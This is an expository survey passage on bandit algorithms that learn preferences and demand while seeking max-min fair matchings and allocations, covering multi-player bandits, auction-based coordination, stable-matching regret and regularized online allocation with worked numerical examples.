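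## Learning preferences and demand while matching fairly

The matching rules in the last few sections assume that the platform knows what each match is worth to each person. Bandit algorithms can learn these values, but the ones described so far mostly assume that an option never runs out. A new platform for shift work doesn't yet know which jobs suit which workers, and each job can take only one person. The platform may still want to protect whoever fares worst.

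### Raising the floor when the values are estimates

In the earlier example, workers A and B compete for two jobs. A values job 1 at 10 and job 2 at 5, while B values job 1 at 4 and job 2 at 1. To find the best minimum, we raise the minimum value required of each pairing until no complete assignment is possible. The highest requirement that still allows one is 4, with A in job 2 and B in job 1.

Now suppose the platform has to estimate the four values from past shifts, and the value of a single shift varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3. After one shift in each pairing, the search picks the wrong assignment about one time in three. After sixteen shifts in each, it is wrong less than one time in a hundred.

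Some estimation errors matter much more than others. The platform's choice is the same whether job 1 is worth 10 or 15 to A, but overestimating what job 2 is worth to B can reverse that choice. The platform therefore needs good data on what job 2 is worth to B, even though it hopes to avoid that match. It can get the data only by sending B to job 2, and each time it does, the worst-off worker gets 1 instead of 4.

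*Max-min regret* is the sum of these losses over all rounds. The loss in each round is the best minimum expected value that any assignment could achieve, minus the lowest expected value that any participant gets. Each round with B in job 2 loses 3, so sixteen such rounds add 16 × 3 = 48 to the regret.

### Learning without a coordinator

Bistritz, Baharav and colleagues (2020), in *My Fair Bandit*, study how to keep this regret low without a central coordinator. In their *multi-player bandit*, each of N players picks one of M options in every round, and players who pick the same option get no reward. Players can't communicate, and they see only their own rewards. Phones looking for a free radio channel face this problem, because two phones transmitting on the same channel interfere with each other.

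The players all keep track of the same floor, and they follow a protocol that repeats four phases:

1. **Exploration.** Everyone picks options at random and updates their estimates whenever they don't collide with another player.
2. **Matching.** Each player picks at random from the options that seem to be worth at least the floor, allowing for error. Players who collide draw again, and the others stay where they are.
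3. **Consensus.** Players who found a free option stay there for M rounds. Anyone still colliding tries every option in turn, which causes a collision for everybody. If no collisions occur, the players know that the matching is complete, and they all raise the floor. From time to time they reset it to zero and search again.
4. **Exploitation.** Everyone plays the matching with the highest floor among those found recently. This phase grows by a third each time.

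With a floor of 3, A accepts either job and B accepts only job 1. If both start at job 1, they collide and draw again. B must draw job 1 again, but A draws job 2 half the time, so on average they collide once more before they settle.

A market usually has several max-min assignments, so the players also have to settle on the same one. Under the protocol, they search at random and keep the first one they reach. For example, suppose two workers both value job 1 at 6 and job 2 at 5. The minimum is 5 whoever gets job 1, so both assignments are optimal. If each worker followed the assignment they preferred, both would go to job 1 and get nothing.

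Because the exploitation phases keep getting longer, T rounds contain only about log T repetitions of the cycle. Bistritz and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than (M + log log T) log T. The log log T term grows slowly, from 2.6 to 3.0 as T goes from a million to a billion.

No algorithm's max-min regret can grow more slowly than log T. In the proof, a single gambler simulates the other players and gives them such high rewards that she is always the worst-off. Max-min regret is then at least as large as her own regret, and Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a lone gambler's regret must grow at least as fast as log T.

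The bound also contains a constant that can be enormous. Suppose there are four options, with values between 0 and 1, and the smallest difference between any two of a player's values is 0.1. The margins of error in the proof shrink so slowly that the guarantee takes effect only after each player has tried each option more than e^6400 times. For the simulations, Bistritz and colleagues cut these margins to a hundredth of their size.

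With that change, the players learned much faster. In a simulated market with four players, only one of the 24 possible matchings achieved the highest minimum, 0.5, and the players found it by the end of the third cycle in all 100 runs. The matching with the largest total, 2.15, had a minimum of 0.25. The fair matching doubled that minimum and reduced the total by 7%, to 2.00.

With the phase lengths used in the experiment, three cycles take roughly 30,000 rounds. This is practical for phones, which can transmit many times a second, but workers who take one shift a day would need more than 80 years.

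Max-min regret also has a weakness as a measure of fairness over time, because it compares the players' rewards with those from the best single assignment. Suppose the players are two workers who both get 10 from the same job and 1 from the other. Any fixed assignment has a minimum of 1, so regret is zero even if the same worker always does the worse job. If they took turns, each would average 5.5.

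### Auctions instead of random search

Random search becomes slow in large groups. According to Leshem, who also worked on the first algorithm, the number of states the search can pass through grows like (2M)^N for N players and M options, which is about ten trillion when there are ten of each. His later algorithm replaces the random search with an auction.

The players first use collisions to settle an order, and can then explore in rotation without colliding. To test a floor, each player keeps a private list of prices, which start at zero for every acceptable option. Players without an option take turns claiming the lowest-priced one on their list. If another player already holds it, the two collide, and the previous holder gives it up and raises their own price for it by 1.

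With a floor of 4, A might claim job 1 first. B then claims it too, because B accepts no other job. A gives up job 1 and raises its price to 1, then takes job 2, which now has the lower price. Both players have a job, so the floor is feasible. If a player still has no option when the auction ends, that player tries every option in turn, and the others learn from the collisions that the floor is too high.

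As in the ordinary search, the group keeps halving the range of possible floors. But new data can move the best floor outside that range, so each cycle begins by retesting both ends and widening the range if necessary.

One such test takes at most N²(N − 1) + N rounds, which is 910 for ten players but 990,100 for a hundred. Regret grows like N³ log T, multiplied by a factor that can be chosen to grow arbitrarily slowly. In a ten-player market, the median regret after six million rounds was about 140,000, compared with about 500,000 reported for an earlier algorithm by Bistritz and colleagues.

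Most of this loss comes from coordinating through collisions. A platform that sees everyone's results can compute the best floor without anybody losing a shift, so its only loss comes from exploration. Leshem's method is useful when participants don't want to reveal what each option is worth to them, because it doesn't require them to share their rewards or estimates.

### Learning a stable matching instead

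A larger body of research has a different aim and usually compares each player's match with the best partner they could have in any stable matching, which the Gale–Shapley algorithm would find for them if the platform knew everyone's values. Each player's shortfall is called their *stable-matching regret*.

Suppose both employers prefer A. The stable matching then gives job 1 to A and job 2 to B, which is the opposite of the max-min assignment. The table shows the regret per round under each measure:

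| | Max-min regret | A's stable-matching regret | B's stable-matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does job 1, B does job 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A does job 2, B does job 1 | 0 | 5 | −3 |

Stable-matching regret therefore protects the claims that people have because employers rank them highly. It gives no priority to B for being worse off.

The problem is easiest to analyse if all employers rank the workers in the same order, an assumption known as *serial dictatorship*. Wang and Li (2025), in *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship*, give an algorithm for this case. The top-ranked worker learns as if alone in the market, the second learns from the jobs that the first isn't currently trying, and so on. With N workers, K jobs and a smallest difference of Δ between any worker's values for two jobs, each worker's regret grows at most like

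N log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ.

The new bound matches a lower bound from 2021, so only the constants can still improve. The best earlier guarantee was K log T / Δ². For ten workers, a thousand jobs and Δ = 0.1, the new bound is about nine times lower, ignoring constants.

The two terms reflect two kinds of loss. A worker who tries a slightly worse job loses only the small difference Δ. But when a higher-ranked worker tries the job that a lower-ranked one should have, the lower-ranked worker may lose much more, so workers at the bottom of the ranking lose from the experiments of everyone above them.

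Learning becomes harder when the jobs change from round to round. In *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets*, Lin, Mauras and colleagues (2026) consider this problem on a freelance platform where each worker has fixed tastes for features such as pay and complexity. The platform sees each job's features before it assigns anyone, but it has to learn how much each worker cares about them.

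A small mistake about one worker can then cause a large loss for another. Suppose both employers still prefer A, who today values job 2 at 5.01 and job 1 at 5.00. The stable matching gives A job 2 and B job 1. If the platform mistakenly concludes that A prefers job 1, A loses 0.01, but B ends up in job 2 and loses 3.

Lin and colleagues prove that no policy can keep every worker's regret low in all such markets. Even with three workers and three jobs, for any policy there is a market in which at least one worker's regret after T rounds is of order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. The proof compares two markets that differ only in one worker's value for one job. A policy that rarely tests this pairing leaves one worker with high regret in the first market, while a policy that tests it often causes large losses across all workers in the second.

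A rough calculation explains the exponent. Telling apart two values that differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² rounds of exploration. If a share Δ of later rounds involve differences smaller than Δ, the platform may get the order wrong in ΔT rounds, and each error may leave somebody substantially worse off. The sum of 1/Δ² and ΔT is smallest when Δ is around T^(−1/3), which makes both terms about T^(2/3). An algorithm by Lin and colleagues achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if near-ties are no more common than this calculation assumes.

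Clients could also write job descriptions strategically to exploit what the platform has learned. For this case, Lin and colleagues guarantee the same rate, but only against a weaker benchmark. Whenever near-ties occur, each worker's benchmark is only a fraction of the value of the best partner they could have in a nearly stable matching. With the method they cite, that fraction is 1/4 for four workers and 1/11 for a thousand.

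### When demand is unknown: a price for each resource

In all these models, the same people take part in every round. But on many platforms, customers arrive one at a time, and the platform doesn't know how many will come or what they will want. The matching rules that raise the lowest service rate avoided this problem by assuming known arrival rates.

Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2021), in *Regularized Online Allocation Problems*, don't need those rates. Their method gives every resource a price and adjusts all the prices after each request. The platform maximises

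total reward + λ × T × (the lowest share of its capacity that any resource has used).

The second part is the max-min term, weighted by λ. T is the number of requests, and resource j has capacity ρⱼT.

Suppose a site shows each visitor one of two advertisements, for a bakery or a clinic. Each advertiser has paid for up to 75 showings per hundred visitors. Visitors click on 6% of the bakery's advertisements and 4% of the clinic's. The site gets the most clicks, 5.5 per hundred visitors, by giving the bakery its full 75 showings and the clinic the other 25. The clinic then gets only a third of what it paid for. If both get 50 showings, the lowest share doubles to two-thirds and clicks fall to 5. The even split is better under this objective if λ is above 0.015.

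For each visitor, the site

1. subtracts each advertiser's current price from its click rate
2. shows the advertiser with the highest result, if that advertiser has showings left
3. compares what each advertiser got with its average allowance per visitor, here 0.75
4. raises the price of an advertiser that got more than its allowance and lowers the price of one that got less, in proportion to the difference.

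If both prices start at zero and each adjustment is 0.008 times the difference, the bakery wins the first visitor by 0.060 to 0.040. Its price rises by 0.008 × 0.25 = 0.002, and the clinic's falls by 0.008 × 0.75 = 0.006. After three visitors, the prices are 0.006 and −0.018, so the clinic wins the fourth visitor by 0.058 to 0.054. The two alternate from then on.

The max-min term allows prices to fall below zero. An ordinary price reflects how scarce a resource is, so it is never negative. A negative price is a bonus for a neglected resource. The method multiplies each bonus by the resource's ρ and limits the sum to λ. If λ is 0.03, the prices settle near −0.01 for the bakery and −0.03 for the clinic, which brings both scores to 0.07. Without the max-min term, the clinic's price would stay at zero, the bakery's would rise to about 0.02, and the bakery would get three-quarters of the visitors.

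If requests come independently from one unknown distribution, regret over T requests against a planner who knew them all in advance grows like √T, which is the best possible rate. If an opponent chooses the requests, the guarantee is much weaker. In a matching problem, it is 1/(1 + 1/ρ) of the planner's result, where ρ is the share of requests that the resource with the smallest capacity can take. This is 43% for the two advertisers, but would be only 9% if the smaller one could take a tenth of the visitors.

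Balseiro and colleagues tested the method on 12 advertisers, with up to 10,000 requests simulated from a statistical model fitted to a publisher's data. Setting λ to 0.01 doubled the lowest share and reduced clicks by only about 4%. In this test, the site knew the click rates before it chose an advertiser. The method can also protect groups of customers. The platform then tracks what each group has received in the same way it would track use of a resource that never runs out.

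### Assumptions that real platforms break

All these guarantees depend on people behaving as the model requires. In Leshem's auction, a player gives up an option whenever someone else claims it. Workers on a real platform might decline jobs that the platform assigned them only so it could learn, just as drivers turn down trips.

People may also misrepresent their preferences. If A pretends that job 2 is worth less than 1, A would appear to be worse off with job 2 than B would be, so the max-min rule assigns job 1 to A. A then gets 10 instead of 5, and B gets 1 instead of 4. Using measured performance instead of reports wouldn't fully prevent this, because A could do job 2 badly on purpose. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025) explicitly assume truthful reporting in *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback*. They study partners who, once matched, still have to choose how to act towards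 each other, such as how much effort a student makes at a university.

The price method rewards exaggeration, just as equal fill rates do. If the clinic asked for 100 showings per hundred visitors instead of 75, it would get about 57 instead of 50. A platform can discourage this by charging for every showing, but that wouldn't work for a food bank.

The third assumption is that values and demand stay the same on average. The multi-player algorithms assume this for every player and option, and also that nobody joins or leaves. A new worker would have no estimates and no place in the agreed order. Pay changes too, as it did when Uber introduced dynamic pricing, so old data about a trip's value may no longer be accurate.

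Changing demand is less of a problem for the price method. In *The Best of Many Worlds*, Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020) prove that a version without the max-min term still has regret of order √T when demand is seasonal. The price of a resource also rises when it is used too quickly, which keeps the stock from running out early whatever the pattern of requests. They leave the combination of the max-min term and demand that changes over time to future work.

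### Combining all three

The multi-player bandits combine unknown values, limited capacity and a max-min aim, but only for a fixed group and in simulations with invented values. Research that uses real data usually leaves out one of the three. *Interactive Recommendations for Optimal Allocations in Markets with Constraints* (2022), for instance, describes a system that learns what users like while respecting each item's capacity, but the system maximizes total benefit. *Interactive Learning with Pricing for Optimal and Stable Allocations in Markets* (2022) adds prices and includes tests on real data.

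| | Learns values | Limited capacity | Max-min aim | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bistritz and colleagues, Leshem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Invented values |
| Wang and Li, Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Invented values |
| *Interactive Learning with Pricing for Optimal and Stable Allocations in Markets* | Yes | Yes | No | Invented and real-world data |
| Balseiro and colleagues, with the max-min term | No | Yes | Partly | A model fitted to advertising data |

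*LTP-MMF* (2023) addresses a closely related problem in ranking. It treats recommendation as a bandit problem in which the reward combines accuracy with max-min fairness between item providers. It updates its estimates after each batch of users and is designed to stop providers from losing exposure just because the system has little data on them. But it measures fairness by exposure, which may not lead to matches.

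No field trial seems to have combined learning, limited supply and the max-min objective. The trials at Timee and CoupLink came closest, since both used predicted preferences and accounted for limited capacity, but neither tried to maximise the lowest outcome.

One could combine them by using the price method with estimated click rates. The max-min term would probably help with learning, because the bonus for a neglected advertiser also produces data about it. But the √T guarantee wouldn't automatically carry over. In *The Best of Many Worlds*, Balseiro and colleagues point out that when rewards become known only after a decision, an algorithm has to explore each possible action, so its regret must also depend on the number of actions.

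A trial would also have to measure the outcome of the worst-off person, which is difficult. Suppose a thousand drivers each have an expected income of £100 a day, with a standard deviation of £20. On a typical day, the lowest earner makes about £35, even though the dispatch rule treats everyone alike. To tell an unfair rule from bad luck, a platform would have to average each driver's income over many days or compare groups of drivers.
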